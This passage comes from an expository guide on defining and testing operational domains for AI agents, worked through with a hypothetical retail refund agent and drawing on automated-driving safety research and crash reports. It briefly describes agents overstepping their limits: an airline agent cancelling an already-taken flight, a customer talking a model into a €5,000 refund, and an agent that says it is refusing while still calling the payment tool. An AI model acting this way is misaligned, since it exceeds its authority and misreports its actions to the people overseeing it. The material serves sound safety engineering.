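In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins turn the advice to start with coarse attributes into a repeated cycle in which engineers add detail only where a hazard analysis shows a need. They tried the method on a robot that carries small packages around an office. The first model contained little more than rooms, corridors, walls and doors. The hazard analysis then showed that some objects might be hard to detect, so the engineers tested the chosen sensors on a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. No single sensor could detect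 all three in every kind of light. The model therefore needed to include the brightness and angle of the light, but not details such as the colour of the carpet.

The retailer could begin in the same way with "customers who want a refund for a delivered item" and run some scenarios against it:

- Someone who received a jacket as a gift asks for the money. The word "customer" now has to distinguish the buyer from the recipient.
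- An order arrives in two parcels a week apart, so the 30 days have to run separately for each item.
- A customer asks for a refund, receives it and then decides to keep the jacket. The record needs to specify whether the agent or the staff should sort this out.

The colour of the jacket makes no difference in any of these, so the record doesn't need it.

Osborne and Hawkins also advise recording the variable that affects safety rather than one of its causes. For a robot in the rain, this may be a wet lens or a slippery floor, which sensors can detect more reliably than rainfall at an exact spot. Similarly, the retailer can limit the number of refunds to an account in the past 30 days rather than exclude "suspicious customers", a condition nobody can check consistently. The limit also restricts how much a dishonest customer can take.

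They also propose a *reduced* domain model, a smaller set of conditions in which a partly failed system can still work safely. If the refund agent lost its connection to the carrier's parcel data, it could still make refunds of up to €50 but would have to leave larger ones to staff.

Osborne and Hawkins had applied their method to only one system when they wrote, and an office is easier to survey than everything customers might type. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street, and suggest comparing the list with data from real use. The retailer has the advantage of old chats between customers and staff, but these are only a starting point because people may write differently to a machine.

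### From a vague message to a checkable action

An agent's record also has to deal with requests that are incomplete when they arrive. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes an "Agentic Job Description" with five parts: 

- The *mission* is the result that the agent should bring about in the world.
- The *workplace* is the set of systems and people it deals with. Park distinguishes software that responds predictably from people, who may refuse.
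- The *scope* sets out its authority and its limits.
- The *operational context* is the information it needs to interpret a request, such as company rules, past cases and descriptions of its tools.
- The *evaluation method* specifies how to establish that the job is done.

The format draws on Michael Jackson's theory of problem frames, which relates a software system to the world around it with the formula

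S, K ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, S is the specification of what the machine does, K is knowledge about the world, and ⊢ means that S and K together imply R. For the refund agent, R is that the customer gets the money back. S is that the agent calls the refund function with the right order and amount. K includes the assumption that the bank transfers the money whenever the function reports success. If the customer has closed the card account, that assumption may be false, and then even a correct call leaves R unmet. The record should therefore contain the assumption and a way to check the result.

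In one of Park's examples, an employee asks a travel assistant to prepare for a business trip to Busan next week. The assistant works out the missing details from the company's travel rules and the employee's past preferences, then makes provisional bookings. It must not book business class against company policy. To confirm that the job is done, it checks the employee's email for the tickets and asks the employee to approve the itinerary.

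Software can check an agent's call exactly, but only after the agent has interpreted the request, and that interpretation may be wrong. The message about the jacket that was too small mentioned neither a refund nor an amount, yet the agent may turn it into a call to refund €64 for the second item in the order. Software can check that €64 is within the €100 limit, but not whether the customer wanted money or a larger jacket.

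Park wants the agent to learn from each confirmed success, and argues that repeated rounds of acting, checking and refining bring the agent ever closer to meeting its requirement. Park offers a formula as proof, but the formula assumes the convergence it is meant to prove. Both of Park's case studies are thought experiments, and Park invites partners to test the method in practice. An agent that learns from its successes may also start to behave differently from the version the company tested. The record should therefore specify what the agent may remember. The simplest choice for the retailer is to let it remember nothing from earlier chats.

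### The refund agent's record

The record below combines these parts for the refund agent, using invented limits. "Exactly" means ordinary software can compare a stored value with the limit. "Estimate" means a person or a model has to interpret language. "Not at all" means nothing available to the software during the chat would show whether the limit is met.

| Line | Inside the domain | Can software check it? |
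|---|---|---|
| Account | The customer has logged in to the account that placed the order | Exactly |
| Person | The account holder, or someone with their permission, is typing | Not at all |
| Language | German or English | Estimate |
| Hours | 8:00 to 20:00, when staff can take over | Exactly |
| Request type | The customer wants money back for an item, or asks about an earlier refund | Estimate |
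| Item | Price up to €100, delivered in the past 30 days | Exactly |
| Condition of item | Unused, apart from trying it on | Not at all |
| Documents | The order, its delivery record, the returns policy and the current chat; no attachments or web pages | Exactly |
| Tools | Order search, refund to the original means of payment, handover to staff | Exactly |
| Amounts | Up to €100 per item and €200 per account in 30 days; above €50, only after the carrier has scanned the return parcel | Exactly |
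| Length of task | Up to 20 customer messages and 12 tool calls; no memory of earlier chats | Exactly |
| Version | The model version, instructions and tool definitions that the engineers tested | Exactly, if the vendor identifies every change |
| Excluded requests | Compensation for delay, damage or lost time; injuries; legal threats; changes to an address or payment details | Estimate |

Software can check eight of the thirteen lines exactly. The share was higher in three benchmarks for agents with specific jobs, where Hong and colleagues found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the rules. Of those rules, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the agent's calls to its tools.

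These shares understate the problem because the lines are not equally important. The three that software can only estimate determine whether the agent should handle the conversation at all. Even a compensation claim would pass all eight exact checks if it came from the right account, during opening hours, about a €40 item that arrived yesterday.

An exact check also depends on the stored value being accurate. If the courier marked a parcel as delivered before handing it over, the software will count the 30 days from the wrong date. If a vendor changes a model without changing its name, the retailer's check of the name will miss the change.

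The two lines that software cannot check are assumptions about customers, and a retailer could misuse them after a loss. Suppose a customer gets a refund for a jacket that turns out to be torn. The retailer might classify the request as out of domain because the jacket had been used, and its harm rate inside the domain would stay at zero. To prevent this, the retailer should count losses from false assumptions as harm inside the domain. It can also limit these losses with conditions that software can check, which is why refunds above €50 require a parcel scan.

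The record also mixes two kinds of limit. The lines on the account, the language and the item describe the request and its circumstances, while those on tools, amounts and length restrict the agent. Osborne and Hawkins would keep limits on behaviour out of the domain and treat them as safety requirements. The retailer can put both kinds in one table, but its testers must keep them separate. A request to refund a €130 coat is outside the domain. If the agent refunds €130 for a €90 coat, it has failed inside the domain, and the failure counts towards the harm rate. If testers treated every breach of a limit as a domain exit, they would leave many of the agent's mistakes out of that rate.

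### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A company can define an agent's domain by listing either the requests it allows or the requests it forbids. A request that nobody anticipated falls outside the domain if the company listed what is allowed, and inside it if the company listed what is forbidden.

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), a paper on automated vehicles, describes a written domain as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one under stated assumptions. A list of what is allowed does this directly, while a list of what is forbidden rules out only the dangers its authors could name.

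The difference affects the miss rate. Suppose the retailer wrote a forbidden list that covered 90% of its out-of-domain requests. Even if the domain monitor recognised everything on the list, it would let the other 10% through. In the earlier calculation, a retailer that tolerated a total risk of 0.2%, and knew nothing about harm from missed requests, needed a miss rate of 2.6% or less. Its forbidden list would therefore have to cover at least 97.4% of out-of-domain requests, and the monitor would have to recognise nearly all of the requests the list covered. Coverage would also keep falling as new kinds of request appeared.

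An allowed list has a drawback too, because it stops harmless requests that nobody foresaw. For example, a customer might ask the agent to split a €30 refund between the two cards that paid for the order. If the list doesn't cover this, the customer has to wait for a member of staff, although the agent could probably have managed it. The vehicle paper similarly notes that the most conservative design might remove the uncertainty at the domain's edge but would compromise the car's mobility. The retailer's equivalent would be to send every chat to its staff.

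An allowed list also doesn't help much if its entries are broad. A list whose only entry is "help customers with their orders" excludes almost nothing. Even the narrower "refund requests" is open to interpretation, as with the customer who wanted a "refund" for a day spent waiting for the courier. Examples of forbidden requests are useful because they show what falls just outside the domain.

The refund agent's record therefore uses both lists. A request must match an allowed type, and the exclusions override the allowed types. If a customer asks for a refund on a kettle and mentions that it burned her hand, the request matches both lists, so the chat goes to a person.

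Some requests belong outside an agent's domain even though the agent could handle them well. Bensalem and colleagues define the domain by legitimacy as well as physical feasibility. In their example, a robot could safely cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. They also allow conditions, so an under-lit corridor stays inside the domain as long as the robot keeps below a set speed. Similarly, the retailer's rule permits refunds above €50 only after the parcel scan.

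### Agents with broad tasks

Much of the refund agent's record is easy to write because the agent has only three tools. A coding agent may have a command line, which can edit a file, install a program or delete a database. A computer-use agent, which looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, can use the same click tool to buy something or cancel an insurance policy. A list of tools hardly limits what such agents can do, and a list of permitted request types may be very long or very vague.

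A company can still write down limits on where the agent works, such as which code repository it may change, which accounts and websites it may use, and whether it can reach live customer data. These limits are fairly exact, but they allow tasks with very different risks. Rewriting the login system needs stronger safeguards than fixing a spelling mistake, even though both may happen in the same repository.

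One proposal is to divide a broad domain into small ones, known as *micro-ODDs*. It comes from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, who were examining rules for the distance between cars. In a simplified version of the rule they studied, two cars travel at the same speed v, and the car behind does not accelerate before it brakes. The car behind then needs a gap of at least

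d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

where ρ is its reaction time, b is the weakest braking it may manage, and B is the strongest braking the car in front may manage. The first two terms give the stopping distance of the car behind, and the last subtracts that of the car in front.

This example assumes a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a reaction time of one second. The braking figures below are in metres per second squared.

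| Domain | Weakest braking behind (b) | Strongest braking in front (B) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road only | 6 | 8 | 49 m |
| Icy road only | 1 | 2 | 255 m |
| Both in one domain | 1 | 8 | 424 m |

A single domain covering both dry and icy roads has to combine the worst values from each, so the car would keep 424 metres behind the next one even when the road is dry, and few people would want such a car. With a separate, smaller domain for each, it can keep 49 metres behind on a dry road and 255 metres on ice.

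Within each small domain, engineers can prove that the gap is sufficient if the stated braking limits hold. The uncertainty is then whether the car has selected the right domain, because the proof assumes that it has. If the car is on ice but has selected the dry-road domain, it keeps a gap of 49 metres when it needs 255, and it may crash even though the proof for dry roads is correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby develop the idea into an architecture for vehicles and similar machines. Each micro-ODD gets its own backup guard, a simple system that engineers can verify by conventional means. In slow traffic, this might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, longer-range cameras could reduce the car's speed earlier and less abruptly. A detector recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the guard, so engineers must also show that the detector is reliable. Bloomfield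 and Rushby expect its task to be rather simple and perhaps achievable without AI.

They did not propose this for coding agents, but a company could try a similar division:

| Small domain | Safeguard | How software could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The agent can write only in the documentation folder | Location of the file |
| Ordinary code | Existing tests must pass, and the agent cannot edit them | Location of the file |
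| Outside software packages | The agent can install only packages on an approved list | Change to the package list |
| Database structure | The change runs on a copy first, and a person approves it | Type of command |

Here the company has defined boundaries that software can check, which keeps the detector simple. But these boundaries only roughly separate safe actions from dangerous ones. A documentation folder may contain a script that runs whenever someone builds the program, so an edit there could do as much damage as a change to the code.

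Boundaries based on purpose would match the danger more closely, but the detector would have to interpret the request. "Clean up the old customer records" might mean removing unused code or deleting people's data. Detecting the right small domain is then the same kind of problem as deciding whether a chat message is a refund request.

Errors by the detector can easily outweigh good safeguards, as can the requests that the refund agent's monitor misses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right safeguard keeps the harm rate to 0.1% of tasks, but the detector selects too weak a safeguard in 1% of tasks, where the harm rate is unknown. If all of those tasks caused harm, the total harm rate would be about 1.1%, and about nine-tenths of it would come from the detector's errors.

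When the detector's confidence is low, the system could apply every safeguard that might be relevant. This turns some dangerous errors into delays, but it doesn't help when the detector gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The detector also has to keep working throughout the task, since an agent that starts by fixing a bug may go on to change the database. Koopman and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for cars, where road conditions change during an emergency stop.

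A company could instead build several narrow agents, each with its own record, and have a coordinating agent distribute the work. Park favours this division because each agent then relies on fewer assumptions about the world. The World Economic Forum adds a rule that a narrow agent may do only what both its own profile and the calling agent's profile permit, so the coordinator cannot pass on powers it lacks. But the coordinator now does the detector's job and can make the same errors, such as sending a request to the wrong agent.

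Even a computer-use agent's current action may need interpretation. Software can read a web page's address exactly and block any site not on a list. But on a permitted shopping site, a button marked "Continue" may open the next page or place an order. A detector that must infer which from the screen can get it wrong, just as the agent can.

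## Testing an agent across its domain

The refund agent's record allows far more requests than the retailer could test. The engineers can try only a sample, so they need a reason to think the agent will handle the rest about as well.

### What coverage measures

*Coverage* is the extent to which a set of tests includes the conditions in a domain that could affect the result. For automated driving, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Developers can fill a gap by inventing a scene, as Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh did in *Scenario Coverage* (2026) by generating one from a written description.

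A coverage figure depends on what the engineers decide to count. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tested a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. They described each image by five attributes: time of day (three values), cloud cover (four), background (six), season (four) and weather (five). Six images are enough to show every value at least once. Showing every pair of values takes at least 30 images, because background and weather alone form 30 pairs, and showing every full combination takes 1,440.

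Each added attribute multiplies the number of full combinations. If the retailer described requests by ten attributes with four values each, there would be 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each combination once would still reveal little about how often the agent fails on it, and no one could list every possible wording of a request.

Software engineers often settle for *N-wise* testing, which includes every combination of values for any N attributes. With N = 2, at least one test would have a customer writing in German about an order that arrived in two parcels. This efficiently finds failures that depend on only one or two conditions. But the tests don't reflect how common each condition is, so the share of tests that fail doesn't estimate the share of real requests that would fail.

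Tests should also cover the edges of the domain, as the UN driving rules require. For exact limits that can be checked in the record, this means testing an item at €100 and another at €100.01, or deliveries made 30 and 31 days ago. For the type of request, testers can write pairs of similar messages that fall on opposite sides of the limit, such as "Refund me for the jacket that came late" and "Pay me for the jacket coming late".

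### How often each kind of request occurs

To turn test results into a harm rate for the whole domain, the retailer needs the operational profile. If p_k is the share of in-domain requests that are of kind k, and r_k is the harm rate for that kind, then

r_in = p_1·r_1 + p_2·r_2 + …

Suppose, with new invented figures, that 90% of the refund agent's in-domain requests are ordinary refunds, which end in harm 0.05% of the time. The other 10% are disputed refunds, in which the customer contests a date or an amount, and 1% of these end in harm. The harm rate is

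0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.145%

Then a courier starts recording the wrong delivery dates, and disputed refunds rise to 40%:

0.60 × 0.05% + 0.40 × 1% = 0.43%

The harm rate has almost tripled, although the agent is the same and every request is still inside the domain. A domain monitor would not raise an alarm. If the retailer tolerated a harm rate of up to 0.2% inside the domain, the agent would exceed that limit once disputed refunds made up more than about 16% of requests. The retailer therefore needs to record the mix it assumed and keep counting both kinds of request. It could also claim only that the rate is at most 1%, which is true for any mix, or leave disputed refunds to the staff.

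A clean test record can hide the problem, as in Kaur's extreme case. If the engineers had tested 3,000 ordinary refunds and no disputed ones, they would have had a 22% chance of seeing no harm. If one in every ten tests had been a disputed refund, that chance would have been about 1.3%.

A language model's reliability also depends on the mix of questions it receives. According to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sent nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which used benchmarks in place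 of real usage data and left estimating real usage profiles to later work.

The retailer can estimate its profile from old chats, but some kinds of request may be missing from them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a range instead of a single share. If m of M logged requests are of a given kind, its expected share lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

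where s is a weight that the assessor chooses to express doubt about the profile before seeing the log. With s = 2 and a log of 200 chats, a kind that never appears gets a range from zero to about 1%. If nobody has tested that kind either, it could add a full percentage point to the harm rate. The range leaves out sampling error, and by the rule of three the true share could be as high as 1.5%.

Repeated runs of one request, like variants of one template, provide less evidence than the same number of separate requests. Tunctürk and colleagues gave three models the same nine web pages about chemicals, ten times each, and asked for the official hazard statements. On the seven pages with more than one statement, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, all on the same page. The 267 usable runs provided as much evidence as between 9 and 267 independent tests would.

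Engineers also test to find and fix faults, and for this they rightly choose hard cases. Zhao distinguishes this *debug testing* from *acceptance testing*, which checks whether a system is reliable enough for its expected use. In a study of IBM software, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults repaired is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate.

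Hard cases can still contribute to that evidence if the engineers know how heavily they oversampled them. Suppose half of 3,000 tests are disputed refunds and half are ordinary ones, and the agent does harm in 15 of the disputed refunds and one of the ordinary ones. The raw harm rate is 0.53%. Weighted by the 90/10 profile of ordinary to disputed refunds, the rate is 0.9 × 0.067% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.16%.

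Zhao gives an example of an acceptance claim for a customer-support model. The company accepts one version of the service, for billing disputes from a stated group of customers, only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. Serious failures include disclosing private account data and falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved. If the test conversations are independent and match real use, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough to meet this condition. The threshold is hypothetical, but the claim is specific enough for someone else to check.

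### Drawing tests from a model of the domain

Three recent methods make parts of this work more systematic. Their demonstrations used a railway model, flight data and image recognition, so none has yet been shown to work on text requests.

The first method, from Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, treats the domain as a probability distribution:

1. Engineers list the things that can occur in the domain and divide their attributes into classes. A stretch of railway track, for example, may be anything from very curved to almost straight.
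2. They give each class a probability, using sources such as weather records and railway statistics.
3. They describe how the attributes depend on one another. It does not snow on hot days, and high-speed lines have few tight curves. An algorithm then works out probabilities for the combinations.
4. A program draws test cases at random from this model, so that common situations come up often and rare ones seldom. It replaces each class with an exact value, such as 87 km/h for "fast".
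5. Engineers run as many tests as they need for the accuracy and confidence they have agreed on.

Wiesbrock illustrates the need for this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by re-weighting their results to match that ratio. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier version of the method with N-wise selection in the experiments in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, and found that the statistics of the test data significantly influenced the results.

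For the number of tests, one of Wiesbrock's formulas is

n ≥ (z_α·√(p(1 − p)) + z_β·√(p_0(1 − p_0)))² / (p − p_0)²

Here p_0 is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the engineers expect. z_α and z_β are values from the normal distribution, set by the acceptable chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If the retailer accepts a harm rate of up to 0.1%, expects 0.05%, and allows a 5% chance of each error, both z values are 1.645 and it needs about 31,500 tests. It could establish the same limit with 3,000 tests, about a tenth as many, if the agent passed them all without a failure. But because the smaller plan allows no failures, an agent with a true harm rate of 0.05% would fail it nearly four times out of five.

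An average over the domain can also hide a high failure rate for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the stated requirement even though the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Setting the requirement for each group separately, and drawing enough tests for each, would fix this.

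Wiesbrock demonstrated the method by modelling a railway, with its tracks, signals, weather and crossing cars, but left a detailed trial on a concrete AI system for later. To use the method for text, the retailer would need classes of messages and the frequency of each. People could estimate the frequencies by labelling old chats, though they would sometimes disagree about the labels.

A harder problem is that the method works best when the failure rate is about the same throughout a class. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt, not its meaning, altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be much less sensitive than this small one from 2023. Even so, a tester who draws the class "disputed refund, German, two items" should try several wordings that customers use, in proportion to their frequency.

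### Deriving the limits from data

Engineers may have plenty of data about a system's surroundings but no good description of its domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the limits from the data instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. A program gives every recorded point i a score function α_i(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards zero with distance. It then combines them into a score for any new condition x:

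α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x))·(1 − α_2(x))·…·(1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The program uses held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, of similar future records. If the engineers also have examples from outside the domain, the program narrows the nearby score functions until those examples score low.

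Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. They knew the true domains, so they could check the results against them at a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, at the 10% threshold it found only 59% of the points in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either.

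They also removed one region from the vertical data. A convex hull, the simplest outline around the remaining points, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the missing region. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples of what to exclude.

The method's main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it finds where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The retailer's old chats contain many compensation claims because staff handle them, so a domain derived from those chats would include the claims. It might also leave out a valid but rare refund for a gift. The retailer must still decide what the agent may do, however much chat data it has.

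For text, the method would also need a way to turn messages into points so that distance reflects the differences that matter. An *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, could do this, since texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But Zhao warns that two messages with similar embeddings do not necessarily ask for the same thing. The two messages about the late jacket share almost all their words, yet only one asks for a refund. The retailer could more safely apply the method to numbers it already has, such as price, days since delivery and messages per chat, to find regions where customers send requests but the engineers have run no tests.

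### Searching for conditions where the model fails

AutoODD is a form of debug testing, in which one AI agent looks for another model's weaknesses. A person defines the attributes and their possible values. The agent chooses one value for each, such as "sunset, overcast, tall mountains, summer, fog", and a tool turns the description into an input, which the model under test passes or fails. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, uses the results to estimate where further failures are likely and how uncertain each estimate is. In a set share of steps, such as one in ten, the Gaussian process overrides the agent's choice of the next test. At the end, the agent summarises the failures in words.

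Martin and colleagues first tested the method on a program that recognised ten digits in ten colours. They created weaknesses by leaving every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random digit-colour pairs out of its training data. The agent was much better at finding the missing digit or colour than at finding the random pairs, because it could notice a pattern and follow it. On the aircraft detector, which had no planted failures, the agent found failures faster with the statistical model's guidance than with random overrides. The search did considerably worse when the agent could consult the statistical model but was free to ignore it.

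This is probably the easiest of the three methods to adapt to text, because the agent already describes its tests in words and could write the customer's messages itself. It would need a way to continue the conversation over several turns and a reliable judge of whether harm occurred, since someone has to decide the right answer to a disputed refund, whereas the right answer for a picture of a 7 is already known. The same message can also produce different results each time it is run, so a single pass or fail may mislead the search.

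A person must still choose the attributes, so a weakness that depends on something nobody listed may go unnoticed. The search is also designed to find failures more often than customers would. The retailer can use the results to decide what to fix or exclude, but the engineers can't estimate a harm rate from them unless they can correct for how the agent picked its tests. That is difficult when a language model picks the tests, because nobody can calculate how likely it was to pick each one.

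### Making out-of-scope requests a test target

All three methods mainly concern conditions within a domain or at its edge. The retailer also needs to know what its agent does with requests clearly outside the domain. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers such requests under the second of six risks, each with its own tests: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The framework combines earlier research, regulators' expectations and experience with one product, an assistant that answers questions about software for clinical research.

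That assistant may explain how to configure the software but must not recommend a treatment. Zhou counts any such recommendation as a failure, even when the medical advice is correct. To test for these failures, a team writes a *policy violation suite*, a set of requests that probe the assistant's limits. For each request, the team states the acceptable response, such as a refusal, a referral elsewhere or an alternative within the rules. Automated checks then look for signs of refusal and for forbidden content.

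Tests of an agent must inspect its tool calls as well as its replies, because the refund agent could write "I can't help with compensation" and still call the payment function. The suite also needs ordinary refund requests. Without them, an agent that refused every request would get full marks.

Zhou also proposes a *frozen regression suite*, a fixed set of important cases and past failures. The team reruns it whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change, and adds attacks that testers discover. This helps the team notice when an update has broken something. But developers will adjust the agent until it passes these cases, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. To estimate the harm rate, the retailer needs requests that the developers have not seen.

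### Who writes the tests and who plays the customer

If the team that defined the domain also writes the tests, it can make the same omission twice. Someone who never thought of gifts when defining "customer" is unlikely to write a test about a gift. The team also knows what its rules mean and may unconsciously write requests that fit them. Wiesbrock wants testing to be independent of development for a similar reason, since tests that rely on the training data cannot reveal a bias in that data. Zhou recommends clearly assigning responsibility for designing, running and reviewing tests, for example to developers, an independent validation group and experts in the field.

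Independent testers who start from the written record may still miss what it leaves out. The retailer should also give them a random sample of old chats and have two people classify each chat separately. Their disagreements would show where the record is unclear, and messages that fit no category would show what it lacks.

Testing an agent on whole conversations requires many customers, so developers often have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people.

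The simulators were more polite and forthcoming than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of those from people. A simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and date at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return under "Sarah". In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made some of the simulators' habits more human but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

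Simulated customers can overstate or understate how well an agent does with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated conversations, it succeeded in 39.0% with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8%. Part of the rise from zero to 30.8% may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, because an agent will sometimes fail a task five times out of five through bad luck. Such bad luck does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

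The agent's success rate also differed between groups of customers, from 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulators also predicted results less accurately for the Black speakers. If the retailer tested only with simulated customers, it could miss a similar difference among its real customers.

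These experiments measured success rather than harm, and the people in them were playing assigned roles. Still, a vague message makes the refund agent more likely to pick the wrong order, so a harm rate measured with customers who write unusually clearly may well be too low. Re-weighting the results would not correct this if the simulator never produced vague messages.

Test results also depend on how testers score conversations. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the benchmark's automatic check compared the final state of a database with the expected state, and could not distinguish a partly completed task from a correct refusal. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

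Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. For the refund agent, simulated customers could help find faults cheaply. The retailer could then estimate the agent's harm rate from conversations with real customers, in which staff record what the agent would have done but make the payments themselves.

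## Limiting tools and permissions

Once staff no longer make the payments, something else has to keep the refund agent within its written limits. A fatal car crash shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on the user to observe a written limit.

### A limit that the car did not enforce

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 km/h on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the steering and speed. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road the whole time.

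The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise vehicles crossing the car's path. It advised drivers in the owner's manual to use the system only on highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. Highway 27A had ordinary junctions, but the driver could still switch Autopilot on there. The car already identified the type of road from satellite positioning and road data. Tesla restricted Autopilot automatically based on other conditions, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt, but not on road type. Christopher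 Hart, a member of the Board, added that the written limit was unclear, since Highway 27A is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read the manual.

The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. Autopilot's design contributed, because it allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods and to ignore Tesla's guidance. The NTSB concluded that the risk of misuse remains unless such systems automatically restrict themselves to suitable conditions. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards that enforce this restriction, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify them.

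The response was slow and patchy. Tesla varied its hands-off-wheel warnings by road type, but in 2017 Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. NHTSA (2018) planned no further action on verification. NHTSA (2020) explained that operating conditions had too many dimensions, that manufacturers' systems differed widely and changed with software updates, and that a single method was "potentially impractical". It also argued that level 2 systems rely on an attentive driver to manage these conditions.

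By then another Tesla driver had died, in a 2019 crash with a lorry at Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method among the contributing factors. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that the Board's chair wrote to Tesla in October 2021 that it had still not responded to the recommendations.

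Ford had restricted the hands-free mode of its BlueCruise system to approved roads. In 2024, two Fords in this mode hit stationary vehicles on approved roads at night at more than 110 km/h, killing three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have handled the situation. Ford had enforced its limit on roads, but the domain it allowed was too wide. The NTSB also found that manufacturers still differed in how they kept drivers to suitable roads, and that there were no federal guidelines for level 2 systems.

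NHTSA's objection is weaker for an enterprise, which only has to verify its own agent's limits, not a whole industry's, and can repeat the tests after every update.

### Why actions are easier to check than messages

The retailer could write the refund agent's limits into the instructions the language model receives with each request. But nothing forces the model to follow them, just as nothing forces drivers to follow Tesla's manual. Hong and colleagues describe a simulated airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against this appeared only in its instructions.

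A limit on the agent's actions is easier to enforce. Each tool call has a name and *typed arguments*, meaning values of a fixed kind such as a number or a date. When the agent wants to refund the jacket that was too small, the model produces something like this:

refund(order = 48213, item = 2, amount = 64.00)

The model cannot move money by writing a tool call. Ordinary software has to carry out the call and can check it first. Customers can phrase a request in countless ways, but the agent has only three tools, and a refund call always has the same three arguments. If a customer talks the model into a €5,000 refund, the call still contains the number 5,000, and the software rejects it.

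The retailer can also design a tool so that some actions are impossible. The refund function above has no argument for a bank account or card number. It always refunds the card used for the order, so nobody can persuade the agent to send the money elsewhere.

### One refund, check by check

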